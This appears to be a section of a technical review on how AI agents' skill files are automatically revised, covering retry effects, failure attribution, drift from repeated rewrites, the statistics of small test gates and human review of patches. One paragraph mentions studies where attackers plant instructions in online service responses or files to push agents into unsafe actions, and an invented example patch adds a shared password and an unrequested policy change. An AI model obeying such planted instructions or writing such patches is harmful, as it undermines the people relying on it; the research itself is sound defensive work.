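The initial skills hardly helped, so the improvement came after the first attempt. Some of it came from retrying, since a task that failed at first could get six attempts in all, and agents sometimes pass on a second attempt with nothing changed. Tan and colleagues checked this on the 87 tasks of one benchmark, SkillsBench. GPT-5.5 solved 35 tasks on its first attempt with the initial skill, and 59 with SkillPlumber. With six attempts and no revision, it solved 51, so retrying alone would have produced 16 of the 24 extra successes.

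It is more informative to ask whether a revised skill keeps working. For the 52 SkillsBench tasks that GPT-5.5 had failed at first, the researchers froze each method's final skills and ran every task three more times:

| Skill | Tasks passed during revision | Average passed per rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Initial skill | 0 | 7.0 |
| SkillRevise | 17 | 7.3 |
| CoEvoSkills | 17 | 13.0 |
| SkillPlumber without labels | 19 | 17.0 |
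| SkillPlumber | 24 | 22.0 |

SkillRevise appeared to repair 17 tasks, but on reruns its skills did about as well as the unrevised ones. A test gate that ran each failed task once and accepted any patch that passed would have let all 17 through. SkillPlumber's advantage over the initial skill is much larger on reruns than in the comparison of six attempts, because its skills succeed more reliably.

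### How much the labels helped

The version without labels still read the full run records, the test feedback and the earlier skills. It recovered five fewer tasks than the full version, missing seven that the full version recovered and recovering two that the full version missed. This is weak evidence, since chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time. The reruns provide slightly stronger evidence, with a difference of 5.0 tasks and a 95% interval from 0.3 to 9.7.

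The full version also used about 50% more tokens for revision, and producing the labels accounted for two thirds of the increase. Repairs lasted equally well in both versions, with about 86% surviving each rerun, so the labels seem to have led to more repairs but not more durable ones. Removing another component, a shared library of diagnostic strategies, lowered the total by only one task.

The evidence is better that the labels change what the root-cause agent edits. In the first round, the versions with and without labels worked from the same skills and run records. The version with labels edited 27 of the 52 lines containing an instruction the original agent hadn't followed, while the version without them edited 13. Labels made little difference to how often the root-cause agent edited lines that the original agent had followed. So without labels, a model reading the whole record tends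 to overlook the ignored instructions.

Some of the problems that a revision fixes are specific to one model. Tan and colleagues tested the other two models on the same 52 tasks with the skills revised using GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 solved 17 tasks with those skills and 26 with skills revised from its own runs, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 18 and 22, respectively. Both did better with the GPT-5.5 revisions than with their own initial skills, with which each solved nine tasks. One model may ignore an instruction that another follows, so a company that changes models should probably recheck patches meant to fix ignored instructions.

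The researchers revised and tested each skill on the same task, so the results don't show how the patch would affect other work. SkillPlumber does not edit scripts, so it could not repair extract.py. Its labels can also be wrong. An earlier study compared a judge's labels with people's, but in this experiment the judge and the agent were the same model, which may misread an instruction during a task and misread it again when judging the run.

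### Patching only when one cause stands out

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillMAS*, put a condition on the diagnosis before any patch. Their system manages a group of agents and their skills, and it proposes a repair only if the record of a failed run points to one dominant cause that an edit could address. For a run ξ in round r, they write the diagnosis as:

```
D_r(ξ) = (c(ξ), u(ξ), b(ξ))
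```

Here c is the dominant cause, such as a missing precondition or steps in the wrong order. The value u is 1 if the run record identifies that cause uniquely, and 0 otherwise. The last item, b, is the type of change to make. Four types repair a skill: adding a guard against an error, reordering steps, narrowing the situations in which agents retrieve the skill, and splitting an overloaded skill in two. A fifth is to send the failure on for analysis of how the agents divide their work, and a sixth is to make no edit.

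A failure is diagnosable if u = 1 and b is one of the four skill repairs. Each run then yields at most one proposal, p:

```
        A+(ξ)    if y(ξ) = 1
p(ξ) =  A-(ξ)    if y(ξ) = 0 and the failure is diagnosable
        ∅        otherwise
```

The value y is 1 if a run passed and 0 if it failed. A+ is a reusable procedure taken from a successful run, A- is a repair, and ∅ means no proposal.

In the French invoice example, if the run record shows that extract.py returned "03/04/2026" and the skill doesn't mention date order, u could be 1 and the repair would be a guard. If the record shows only that the script ran, u should be 0 and the system should leave the skill unchanged. Warp's improver had no such rule when it proposed an edit after Ben's comments in the demo.

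Cook would object to the idea of a single dominant cause, and the rule does handle combined causes badly. If the skill is vague about dates and the script sometimes swaps them, there may be no dominant cause, so nobody repairs either problem. It would be better to send such cases to a person. The rule is still a sensible limit on automatic edits, because a patch based on a guess can do harm, and waiting for a clearer failure usually does little harm.

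The weak point is u, which a model sets after reading the record. A model that can pick the wrong cause can also be wrong about whether that cause is the only plausible one. Pan and colleagues report good overall results, but those results don't isolate the effect of the rule.

Another of their tests does support looking for causes outside the skill. On 134 household tasks in a simulated environment, the original agents with their original skills solved 102. With the improved skills but the original division of work, they solved only 92. With the improved skills and a new division of work, they solved 126. A set of skills can therefore lower performance because of how a system divides the work, even when the same skills help under a different division.

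### Comparing failed runs with successful ones

It is hard to choose between possible causes from a single run, so some systems compare many runs. *SKILLNEO* (Ma, Miao and colleagues, 2026) instructs its proposer to rank suspected causes by how many failed runs each explains, then check them against the runs that passed. A suspected cause that appears just as often in passing runs probably isn't the cause of the failures.

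One task was to report security flaws in the software packages that a program needs in production. A failed run reported 22 findings, whereas passing runs had three, because the agent had also scanned packages that only developers use. The agent had carefully checked that its report matched its scan, but this check, which was already in the skill, couldn't catch a scan that was too broad. The next revision of the skill stated which packages to scan, and all three runs with it passed.

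In another task, on detecting gravitational waves, a version of the skills scored zero although each of its three runs passed eight of nine checks. All three runs used a 15 Hz cutoff for a search that needed 20 Hz, even though a separate skill already contained the correct figure. The repair put the two settings next to each other, and all three new runs passed. A check for an existing rule, like Salesforce's, would have found the 20 Hz rule but would not have shown that the agent failed to apply it.

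SkillNEO's records also show whether the agent opened the skill. If it didn't, the proposer can revise the skill's description instead of its instructions.

The proposer is also told not to revise a skill just because of an error the agent recovered from. This avoids many pointless edits, but it could hide serious problems like mabl's defect with a score of 95. A recovered error that recurs in most runs and wastes several minutes each time probably deserves a patch.

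Successful runs can also show what a patch must not change. *SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) pools sessions from many users and groups them by skill. An agent reads the failed and successful sessions together. It treats what worked in the successful sessions as "invariants" that the edit must preserve, and what went wrong in the failed ones as faults to fix.

This could have prevented the regression in the invoice skill. Successful runs on American invoices would have shown the agent correctly reading 04/05/2026 as 5 April. A proposer that treated this reading as an invariant couldn't have told the agent to read every date as day first, and would have had to limit the new rule to some suppliers. The protection depends on the records including American invoices, and on the proposer working out which parts of a successful run mattered. A run can succeed despite a bad instruction,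 and a proposer that treated that instruction as an invariant wouldn't correct it.

A small test by Ma, Yang and colleagues suggests that editing a skill helps more when the agent lacks information than when the task requires judgement. On three purpose-built requests, one round of revision raised the score for saving a report from 28.3% to 100%, because the agent had lacked details such as where to save the file. The score for interpreting deadlines, which takes more judgement, rose only from 41.1% to 48.0%. Three requests are too few to confirm this, but it makes sense that adding a missing fact helps more than telling a model to reason better.

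### Twenty runs and eight failures

Suppose a firm has records of 20 runs of the invoice skill, and the agent entered the wrong date in eight of them. The proposer suspects two factors. Factor A is that the agent never opened the skill's reference file on suppliers. Factor B is that the supplier was foreign.

| | Failed | Passed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With A | 6 | 1 | 6/7 = 86% |
| Without A | 2 | 11 | 2/13 = 15% |
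| With B | 7 | 9 | 7/16 = 44% |
| Without B | 1 | 3 | 1/4 = 25% |

The failure rate is 70 percentage points higher with A than without it, and 19 points higher with B than without it. If neither factor were connected with failure, chance would produce an association at least as strong as A's about 0.4% of the time, and one at least as strong as B's about 47% of the time. B appears in most of the passing runs because most of the firm's suppliers are foreign, but someone who read only the failed runs would choose B as the cause, since it appears in seven of the eight.

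Factor B's trap also exists in real data. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) examines tests in which attackers try to make an agent do something unsafe. Responses from online services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks, but they also carried the attack in 84.6% of the test tasks that could be classified, so their high share of successes doesn't show that agents are especially vulnerable to them. After adjustment for other differences, the data could not show that service responses were more or less dangerous than local files.

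Factor A looks much more convincing, and a proposer might reasonably draft a patch that tells the agent to always open the supplier file. But the patch would not help if A accompanies the failures without causing them. For example, the six failed runs with A may all have involved badly scanned invoices. The bad text could have caused the wrong dates, and the agent could have spent so long repairing it that it never opened the file.

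More records of the same kind would make the association more certain without revealing its cause. An analyst could compare just the scanned invoices with each other, but only if someone had thought of scans and recorded which invoices were scanned. Other differences may not have been recorded. If a proposer checks dozens of possible factors, some will match the failures by chance.

### Rerunning with the factor changed

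Testing whether A matters requires changing A and keeping everything else the same. The firm could return each of the six failed runs with A to the point just before the agent entered the date. It would then continue each run ten times with the supplier file added to what the agent has read, and ten times with nothing added.

Suppose 45 of the 60 unchanged runs fail again. If 43 of the 60 runs with the file also fail, the missing file made little difference. If only nine fail, the missing file was a cause, and the patch is worth trying. The unchanged runs are necessary because some failures go away without any change. GPT-5.5, for example, passed an average of seven of its 52 failed tasks with the skill unrevised.

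Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to meet roughly this standard before they claim that something in an agent's history caused its behaviour. They argue that someone who labels a finished transcript just by reading it cannot tell a cause from something that happened alongside it. They had two language models classify 41 papers on agent failure. One model found one paper that restored a saved state partway through a run and continued with the same agent, and the other found three.

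Reruns can also mislead if the saved state they start from is incomplete. In a test without a language model, Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the state of a simulated environment at 24 points, restored each one several times, and continued from each copy. The copies always agreed with one another. But when tools failed at random 5% of the time, the copies differed from the original run in nine of the 24 cases, and at a 20% failure rate they differed in 20. The saved state omitted the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when a tool would fail. Once the researchers saved that too, all 24 matched. The final scores never differed, so the mismatches might not have mattered in practice, but they show why a team should compare its reruns with the original run as well as with each other.

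The firm should restart the agent from a point before it entered the wrong date in the ledger. If the wrong date is already there when the firm adds the supplier file to the agent's history, the agent will have the right information and a wrong ledger entry, a combination that might never occur in normal work.

For a skill patch, rerunning the whole task with the old and new versions is simpler. This tests whether the patch helps, but not necessarily why. To check whether the content of the new line matters, a team could add a third version with an irrelevant line of the same length in its place. If that version also helps, the diagnosis behind the patch was probably wrong.

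### How well models find the failing step

Reruns take time and money, so automated diagnosis often relies on a model reading the run record. Researchers have been measuring how well this works since 2025, when the Who&When benchmark appeared. It contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents, with labels for the agent responsible and the step where the decisive error occurred. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines that step as the earliest one whose error makes the system fail.

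*AgenTracer* reported that the leading reasoning models of the time were generally less than 10% accurate at finding the cause of a failure. A small model trained specifically for this task beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 by up to 18%.

By October 2026, ordinary models were doing better. *DeFA* (2026) reports results on Who&When for three models that examined each run one step at a time:

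| What the model had to find | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The responsible agent | 41 to 47% |
| The exact step | 22 to 27% |
| The step, give or take one | 41 to 42% |
| The step, give or take three | 59 to 61% |

*ReCast* (2026) used the same approach with GPT-5.6 Luna, Qwen3.5-27B and DeepSeek V4 Flash, on Who&When and a newer benchmark, TraceElephant. The models found the exact step between 11% and 32% of the time. In both papers, these results are baselines that the researchers aimed to beat with their own methods, and the models in *ReCast* were not the strongest available, so a company could probably do better. Still, a reviewer shouldn't accept a model's choice of step without checking it.

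A roughly correct step number can still save the reviewer work. If the model picks step 40 of a 200-step run, the reviewer can read steps 37 to 43 first. Based on the *DeFA* figures, the decisive error would be there about 60% of the time. In the other cases, the reviewer would have to keep looking, and might instead mistake a harmless oddity near step 40 for the error.

Some of the measured errors may be disagreements about the right answer. If an agent misreads a date at step 12 and skips a check at step 30 that would have caught the mistake, people can reasonably blame either step. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore introduced a benchmark that allows for several expert perspectives on one failure.

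*Who&When Pro* avoids much of this ambiguity by creating the failures. It replays a successful run exactly up to some point, inserts an error, and lets the run fail, so the location of the error is known. It contains 12,326 failed runs made this way, with text, images and video. However, *DeFA* notes that some of these runs have more than one acceptable answer. Inserted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than the ones agents make themselves, and information left over from the benchmark's construction can reveal where they are. *BLADE* (2026) removed this information for its tests.

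*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which introduced TraceElephant, instead gives the model a fuller record of each run. This puts the model in a situation closer to that of mabl's investigator, which can check a suspected cause against the source code.

Agent and step accuracy also measure only part of the diagnosis that a skill patch needs. A model could correctly pick the message in which the agent entered 4 March, but the reviewer would still have to find out whether the skill gave the wrong date order, gave the right one that the agent ignored, or didn't mention dates.

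## Experiments on what repeated skill changes do to performance

Finding the right cause helps with one patch, but an agent may revise a skill dozens of times. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied an extreme case, in which a model repeatedly rewrites a skill without any feedback on whether the last rewrite helped.

The skills they started from were worth preserving. *SkillsBench* (2026), the benchmark that Tan and colleagues also used, compares agents that have no skill, a skill curated by people, or a skill that the model wrote for itself. According to the results that Guo and colleagues cite, curated skills raised the average pass rate of 18 agent configurations by 16.6 percentage points, while agents with self-written skills did worse than agents with none. People evidently put something into skills that models leave out. The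 benefit of curated skills differs sharply between fields, however, according to *SkillCorpus* (2026), and some tasks go worse with them.

### Thirty rewrites without feedback

The researchers gave a model an expert's skill and a one-sentence description of its topic, and told it to identify problems and improve the text. The model saw no tasks, run records or grades. Each rewrite became the input for the next round, for 30 rounds. Six models, including GPT-6.1-Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.7-Plus, did this, and each then worked with the skills it had rewritten. Only the main skill file changed, not any scripts or reference files.

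On the 87 SkillsBench tasks, the average pass rate fell by 7.1 points after one rewrite, 10.9 after five and 14.6 after 30, so about half the damage came from the first rewrite. All six models ended up below their starting point, by between 10.3 and 23.0 points. Two sets of questions, on logic and on medical calculations, gave similar results:

| Average score | Expert's skill | After 30 rewrites | No skill |
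|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | 40.2% | 25.7% | Not tested |
| LogicBench | 86.2% | 71.4% | About 71% |
| MedCalc-Bench | 89.7% | 78.7% | 81.1% |

On the two question sets, the rewritten skills were worth about as much as having no skill.

The losses were much larger when two of the models rewrote the rules that an airline and a shop gave their customer-service agents. GPT-5.6-Luna's pass rate fell from 64.0% to 25.6%, and GPT-6.1-Sol's from 72.6% to 18.9%. This makes sense because a company's refund rules are partly arbitrary, so a model can't work them out from general knowledge.

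### What the rewrites removed

To find out what had gone missing, Guo and colleagues had each model write ten skills from the topic sentence alone. They split the expert's skill into items, such as list entries, paragraphs and code blocks, and a judge model counted how many of the ten self-written skills contained each item. For the invoice skill, the two extremes might look like this (both lines are invented):

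```
In all ten:  Copy the supplier, the amount and the invoice date.
In none:     Invoices from the Lyon depot show the delivery date
             at the top. Use the date in the footer.
```

The line about Lyon is there because the firm once paid a series of invoices late. A model asked to improve this skill has no way to find this out, so the line looks like clutter.

Across the six models and three benchmarks, 84.2% of the items that appeared in all ten self-written skills survived 30 rounds, compared with 23.1% of the items that appeared in none of them. On SkillsBench, the first rewrite dropped about half of the items that appeared in none, and only 6% of the lost items were back by round 30.

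To test whether removing these items was harmless, the researchers put lost items back into the final skills. On SkillsBench, restoring only the items that the model never wrote by itself recovered 8.8 of the 14.6 lost points. Restoring only the other lost items recovered 4.4. Restoring all the lost items recovered 10.2, so part of the loss probably has another source, such as text that the models added.

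A test in the other direction gave consistent results. For two of the models, the researchers deleted just under a quarter of the original skills' text. The average pass rate fell by 4.6 points when they deleted material the model never wrote by itself, and rose by 0.6 points when they deleted other material.

The lines a patch removes therefore deserve at least as much attention as the lines it adds, and an oddly specific line may be the most valuable one in the file. A team could generate ten skills from the topic, as the researchers did, and require a person's approval for any patch that deletes an item found in none of the ten. Guo and colleagues suggest a similar safeguard as future work. They also marked such items in the original skill and told the agent to follow them as written, which raised the SkillsBench pass rate by an average of 4.8 points without changing any of the instructions.

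### How far this result applies

The direction of the effect is better established than its size. Over 16 repeats of the whole benchmark, GPT-5.6-Luna's pass rate with the original skills had a standard deviation of 3.9 points. Its pass rate with the rewritten skills was lower in all 16 repeats, by an average of 13.2 points. But in a later batch of runs, the losses from rewritten skills were about half as large as in the earlier runs, at 5.8 points for GPT-5.6-Luna and 6.9 for GPT-6.1-Sol.

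These losses can't be generalized to Warp or Salesforce, whose improvement loops use feedback. The proposers in those loops work from people's comments, which contain information that the model doesn't have. They also propose small edits, and changing one line leaves the line about Lyon intact. The experiment is closer to Hermes's optional merging of overlapping skills, in which a model rewrites whole files without testing the result. It also resembles asking a chatbot to tidy up a skill.

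### Drift in loops that do have feedback

Feedback slows this kind of loss but doesn't rule out drift. *SKILL-KD* (2026) examined the edit histories of skills that agents had repeatedly patched and found three patterns. Sometimes each patch moved a rule toward the latest case. Other skills filled up with patches that were individually correct but recorded incidental details of particular tasks. Some patches overwrote useful guidance.

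The best example is a rule about units in answers. One patch told the agent to keep units, because the right answer to a question had been "10 mg". A later patch told it to drop units that the question already stated, such as "(kg)". Another changed the rule for currencies. Each edit was reasonable, but the agent making it could not see which cases the existing wording was meant to cover. An agent that could follow links back to the earlier runs replaced the patched rule with two stable ones, one for units stated in the question and one for currency symbols in the source document.

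This is an argument against Nous Research's advice to keep "lessons, not logs" in skills, unless each rule links to the runs that prompted it, which would take very little space.

A collection of skills can deteriorate in the same way. *Library Drift* followed an agent's skill library over 100 rounds of difficult programming problems. Retiring skills with poor results, capping the number of active skills, and guiding how the agent wrote new ones together raised the share of held-out problems solved at the first attempt from 25.8% to an average of 58.4% in the later rounds. Retiring skills too early did slight harm. Hermes's curator archives skills for disuse rather than for poor results, so it would keep a harmful skill that the agent opens every day.

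### SkillOpt's limits on each change

The obvious protection against drift is to keep each change small and test it. *SKILLOPT* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does both. It needs tasks that software can score, and it divides them into three sets. The proposer learns from the training tasks, the system tests each change on the selection tasks before accepting it, and the researchers use the test tasks only to report final results.

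The agent first attempts a batch of 40 training tasks. The proposer, a separate model, reads the failed and successful runs in groups of eight and looks for problems that several runs share. It drafts edits that add, delete or replace text, merges duplicates, ranks the rest and keeps the top few. The default limit is four edits at a time, falling to two later in training. The limit is meant to prevent wholesale rewriting that erases useful rules.

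The agent then attempts the selection tasks with the patched skill, and the system applies this rule:

```
Accept the patch only if  S(patched) > S(current)
S = average score on the selection tasks
```

A tie counts as a rejection. The system records each rejected patch and the resulting drop in score, and the proposer reads these records before it drafts more edits in the same pass through the training tasks.

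One passage of the skill is protected from ordinary patches and can change only in a step at the end of each pass, starting with the second. In that step, the system runs the same 20 training tasks with the skill from the end of the previous pass and with the current one, then sorts the tasks into those that improved, regressed, kept failing or kept passing. The proposer uses this comparison to write longer-term guidance in the protected passage. This guidance must also pass the gate. The rest of the skill isn't protected, so a line like the one about Lyon could still disappear if no selection task depended on it.

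With GPT-5.5 as the agent, SkillOpt raised the average score on six benchmarks from 58.8% without a skill to 82.3%, a gain of 23.5 points. The gain was 24.8 points when GPT-5.5 ran inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 19.1 points inside Claude Code, each over five benchmarks. Human-written skills are a stronger comparison than having no skill. They averaged about 73.7% on the same six benchmarks, 8.6 points below SkillOpt, and most of that difference came from a mathematics benchmark on which the human-written skill hardly helped.

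The final skills behind these gains contained only one to four accepted edits, so the results are weak evidence of how a skill would perform after 30 such edits.

Yang and colleagues never ran the system without the gate, so its contribution is also unclear. They did remove other parts on three of the benchmarks. Without the protected guidance and the proposer's notes on what had worked before, the spreadsheet score fell from 77.5% to 55.0%, but the other two scores fell by less than two points. Removing the limit on edits lowered scores by 1.8 to 4.0 points, which could be noise, since what appears to be the same default setting scored 61.3% on the mathematics benchmark in one comparison and 56.5% in another.

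### Skill-V's check on its own criteria

SkillOpt can detect that a patch raised the score, but cannot identify which instruction was at fault. *SKILL-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) attaches to each skill a rubric that states when the skill applies and what an agent following it should visibly do. Each criterion has a weight. A run passes if the weighted share of criteria it meets reaches a threshold and it violates no mandatory criteria.

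The system then compares the rubric's verdict with what happened in the task:

| | Task succeeded | Task failed |
|---|---|---|
| Run passed the rubric | They agree | The rubric may be too lenient or incomplete |
| Run failed the rubric | The rubric may be too strict | They agree, but the procedure may need repair |

If the rubric for the invoice skill required the agent to copy the supplier, amount and date and to add 30 days, the run on the French invoice would pass, although the firm paid a month early. The disagreement between the passing result and the early payment suggests that the rubric, and perhaps the skill, leaves out something about dates. Ma, Qian and colleagues note that it doesn't prove the skill caused the failure.

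On stored runs, a proposed revision must not disagree with the outcomes more often than the current version, reject more successful runs, or have lower balanced accuracy, which gives successes and failures equal weight. This should prevent the shifting that *SKILL-KD* found in the rule on units, as long as the earlier cases are still stored.

This check takes little work because it uses old records, but it shows only that the new criteria predict past outcomes at least as well as the old ones, not that an agent will do better with the revised skill. A revision can also change the skill's procedure, and the old runs contain no evidence about steps that no agent has tried. New skills go into use without this check.

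Skill-V performs well overall, with success rates of 95.3% on simulated household tasks and 85.9% on simulated online shopping. But it trains the agent's model while revising the skills, so these figures don't show how much the revisions alone contributed.

### What a final score can hide

In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) had agents trade in simulated markets for five episodes. The agents could revise their skills after each one. Because a single final score can hide the loss of an earlier ability, the researchers froze a copy of the skill at every stage and tested it on episodes that the agent never learned from.

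The experiment compared five methods, including SkillOpt. The scores below are relative to an agent that learned nothing between episodes. The last column shows how much more of an early ability the agent lost while learning about unrelated markets, so lower is better there.

| Method | Overall gain | Similar tasks | Changed conditions | Extra loss of early ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillBoost | 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.54 | -0.21 |
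| SkillOpt | 0.55 | 0.76 | -0.27 | 0.53 |
| Trace2Skill | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.29 | -0.48 |
| SkillX | -0.06 | 0.25 | -0.09 | -0.66 |
| SkillGrad | -0.08 | 0.56 | -0.38 | -0.22 |

SkillOpt had the second-highest overall gain. But when the researchers changed how the market information looked or who else was trading, it did worse than the non-learning agent. It also lost more of its early ability. Declines occurred in 20.8% of cases, slightly less often than for the non-learning agent, but they averaged 5.6 points instead of 3.1. A reviewer who checked a few cases could easily miss these larger drops.

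The researchers also reversed a market rule partway through to see whether agents would correct what they had learned. No method did so reliably.

This comparison may not be a reliable ranking of the methods. SkillBoost, the winner, is the researchers' own method. SkillOpt learned from one episode at a time instead of batches of 40. In Yang and colleagues' own tests, it scored 47.5% on spreadsheet tasks with a single training example, compared with 78.0% with the full set. All the tasks in the comparison involved trading, where results depend heavily on luck.

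The most useful result for anyone building a test gate comes from a separate comparison. Lin and colleagues ran a generic skill updater with and without safeguards that rejected any candidate that failed to improve on the current skill or caused regressions. They then tested all the candidates, accepted or not, on unseen episodes:

| | No safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Validation agreed with the unseen episodes | 56.9% | 55.8% |
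| Accepted a harmful change | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| Missed an improvement | 0.0% | 16.5% |

The safeguards halved the number of harmful changes by accepting far fewer changes, not by predicting results better. That is still a good tradeoff for a skill that handles payments.

When the updater had four candidates to choose from instead of one, performance rose slightly on similar tasks, by 0.19, but fell by 1.46 under changed conditions. The best candidate was better than before, but the updater often failed to pick it.

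### How much chance affects a small test gate

One reason that validation predicts so badly is that test sets are often small. If an agent has a true pass rate p on tasks of some kind, and a gate uses n independent tasks, the standard error of the measured rate is:

```
SE = √( p(1 - p) / n )

With p = 0.5 and n = 24:
SE = √( 0.25 / 24 ) = 0.102, or about 10 percentage points
```

So an agent that would pass half of all such tasks will score between about 40% and 60% on roughly two in three sets of 24 tasks.

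Suppose the current skill scored 12 out of 24, and the gate uses SkillOpt's rule, so a patch needs at least 13. The table shows how likely the gate is to accept patches of different true quality. The third column assumes that the proposer submits ten patches of equal quality. The last column assumes that the gate has 96 tasks, of which the current skill passed 48.

| True pass rate with the patch | One patch, 24 tasks | At least one of ten, 24 tasks | One patch, 96 tasks |
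|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, harmful | 11% | 70% | 2% |
| 50%, no effect | 42% | Over 99% | 46% |
| 60%, helpful | 79% | Over 99% | 97% |

A single harmful patch has an 11% chance of getting through, but a proposer that keeps submitting them will probably get one accepted. If the system tests ten useless patches and keeps the best, that patch will score about 66% on average. Its 16-point gain is entirely luck, but a person who sees only the winning patch and its score can't tell that. A gate should therefore report how many candidates it tested.

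The current skill's score also depends on luck. If the skill truly passes half the tasks but happened to score nine when the system tested it, the harmful patch needs only ten passes and will get them about half the time. After a lucky patch wins, the skill's recorded score is too high, so good later patches may fail to beat it.

Using 96 tasks keeps out nearly all the harmful patches in this example but admits slightly more of the useless ones, because the rule accepts even a tiny lead. The useless patches don't lower the score, but they make the skill longer, as in the bloated skills *SKILL-KD* describes. Requiring a minimum gain would exclude most of them.

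All these figures are based on the assumption that task results are independent and that the agent is equally likely to pass every task. Real test sets usually contain some tasks that an agent nearly always passes and others that it nearly always fails. Scores will then vary less between runs on the same tasks than the formula suggests, but they will still depend on which 24 tasks the team chose.

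Comparing the two versions task by task helps show whether a higher score could be due to chance. Suppose a patch makes the agent pass five tasks it failed before and fail two it passed, raising the score by 12.5 points. If the patch had no effect and each of the seven changes was equally likely to go either way, at least five would be improvements about 23% of the time. If eight tasks had changed, seven would have to be improvements to make chance an unlikely explanation, since at least seven would be improvements by chance about 3.5% of the time. The list of changed tasks is also more useful to a reviewer than the total score because it shows what the patch broke.

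Running each task several times, as Tan and colleagues did, reduces the effect of luck in individual runs, but it doesn't help with situations that the test set leaves out. If none of the 24 invoices is American, the patch that makes the agent read every date as day first will pass however often the team repeats the test. A gate can detect a regression only in the kinds of work its test set includes, and only if the effect is large compared with the noise.

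### A trial with Copilot Studio agents

These problems affected the result of a trial in the summer of 2026. Students at MIT, working with a Microsoft team, tested whether agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio could write useful skills from records of their own runs. Of 104 employee support queries, they used 80 to write the skills and kept 24 deliberately hard ones for testing. Each version of the agent made 120 test runs, which is consistent with five attempts at each test query.

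Without a skill, the agent succeeded in 39 of the 120 runs, or 32.5%. The students tried eight skills. Each was either a checklist of what to do and when to stop or a map of who may do what with which resource. The skills drew on either mostly successful runs or a mixture, and came with or without worked examples. All eight beat the baseline. The best, a checklist drawn from mostly successful runs with worked examples, reached 59.2%, a gain of 26.7 points with a 95% confidence interval from 15.0 to 39.2.

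Some improvement seems likely, since all eight skills showed gains. But the 26.7-point gain is the largest of eight measured on the same 24 queries, and the average was only 12.4 points. Adding worked examples to the checklist raised the success rate by 12.5 points when the skill came from successful runs, but by less than one point when it came from mixed runs. Examples may help only when the skill comes from successful runs, or the best skill may have scored well partly by luck. The confidence interval can't distinguish between these explanations. It is about as wide as it would be if all 120 runs were independent, although repeated attempts at the same query are not, and it doesn't account for choosing the best of eight skills.

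The students could learn more by running the winning skill on new queries. They tested only one round of skill writing. A second round, based on runs of agents that already had the skill, would begin to show whether the gain lasts as the agent keeps changing its instructions.

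## What human reviewers catch and miss

A test gate with 24 tasks lets some harmful patches through, and many systems rely on a human reviewer to stop them. The reviewer's success depends first on whether the fault is visible in the patch.

### Faults that show in the text

Suppose the proposer responds to the swapped date on the French invoice with this patch, which is invented and unusually bad:

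```
 2. Copy the supplier, the amount and the invoice date.
+   All our suppliers are in the EU, so read dates as day first.
+   Enter invoices under €500 without a purchase order.
+   If the ledger is locked, log in as "accounts" with lyon-2026.
```

A clerk could reject this change without opening the run record. The claim about suppliers is false, because the firm also buys from American companies. The line on purchase orders goes beyond the correction, which was about dates, and conflicts with the firm's policy of matching every invoice to an order. The last line puts a password in a file that many people and agents can read. A scanner will probably find passwords more reliably than a tired person, but only someone who knows the firm is likely to notice the false claim about its suppliers.

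Reviewers comment on faults they can see. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) report in *Plausible Is Not Enough* that analyses of review comments on agents' pull requests have identified concerns about documentation, refactoring, coding style, testing and security. A reviewer can spot most of these in the change itself.

Other faults don't show in the text, however carefully someone reads it:

| What the patch doesn't show | Where a reviewer could find it |
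|---|---|
| Whether the diagnosis is true | The run record, and reruns with the suspected cause changed |
| When an agent will open the skill | Test requests, with the other skills installed |
| Whether the edit conflicts with another skill | The other skills that agents load for the same tasks |
| What earlier edits add up to | A comparison of the current file with a much older version |

A patch might change an invoice skill's description from "Use when a PDF invoice arrives" to "Use for supplier documents". If the firm also has a skill for delivery notes, the agent may now open the invoice skill for those too. A reviewer who sees only the changed line has no reason to think of the other skill, so the change looks like a harmless simplification.

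### The closest study to a skill patch

None of the studies described here asked people to review skill patches. Most used code, commands or the work of a web-browsing agent. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) comes closest, because its participants revised a model's written instructions, with or without a growing set of test cases. The researchers compared the model's answers to 20 held-out questions under the original and revised instructions.

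Four participants' revisions changed none of the 20 answers when they worked without the test cases, but every participant changed at least one answer when they had them. Revisions changed an average of 3.25 answers without the test cases and 4.25 with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The study counted changed answers, which may not have been better, and its participants wrote the instructions themselves. Still, it shows that a person can finish revising an instruction without changing the model's behaviour on any of the test questions.

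The other studies examined tasks less similar to reviewing skill patches. A three-line English patch is easier to read than most code, but a programmer can work out exactly what code means, whereas the effect of an instruction depends on the model that uses it. The percentages below are therefore poor estimates of how many bad skill patches people would catch, though the kinds of mistakes people made seem more likely to carry over.

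### Missing an error that is on the screen

Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to judge whether assertions written by a model were correct. An assertion is a line of code stating what must be true of a function's result. The programmers saw each assertion with a short function and a description of the function's purpose.

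Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about as many as they would have caught by guessing. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. For example, one function returned the items that two lists had in common, without duplicates. The incorrect assertion failed if an item appeared twice in the first list, and only 10% of the participants who saw it noticed. Programming experience didn't predict accuracy.

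Everything needed to find these errors was on the screen, which is often not true of a skill patch. To see what such accuracy would mean for sign-off, suppose a proposer submits 100 skill patches, 20 of them faulty, and the reviewer judges them as well as these programmers judged assertions:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 80 sound patches | 59 | 21 |
| 20 faulty patches | 10 | 10 |

Review would lower the share of accepted patches that are faulty from 20% to about 15%. It would also reject 21 sound patches to stop 10 faulty ones. That might be worthwhile for a skill that handles payments, but the reviewer's approval would add little assurance that a patch is sound.

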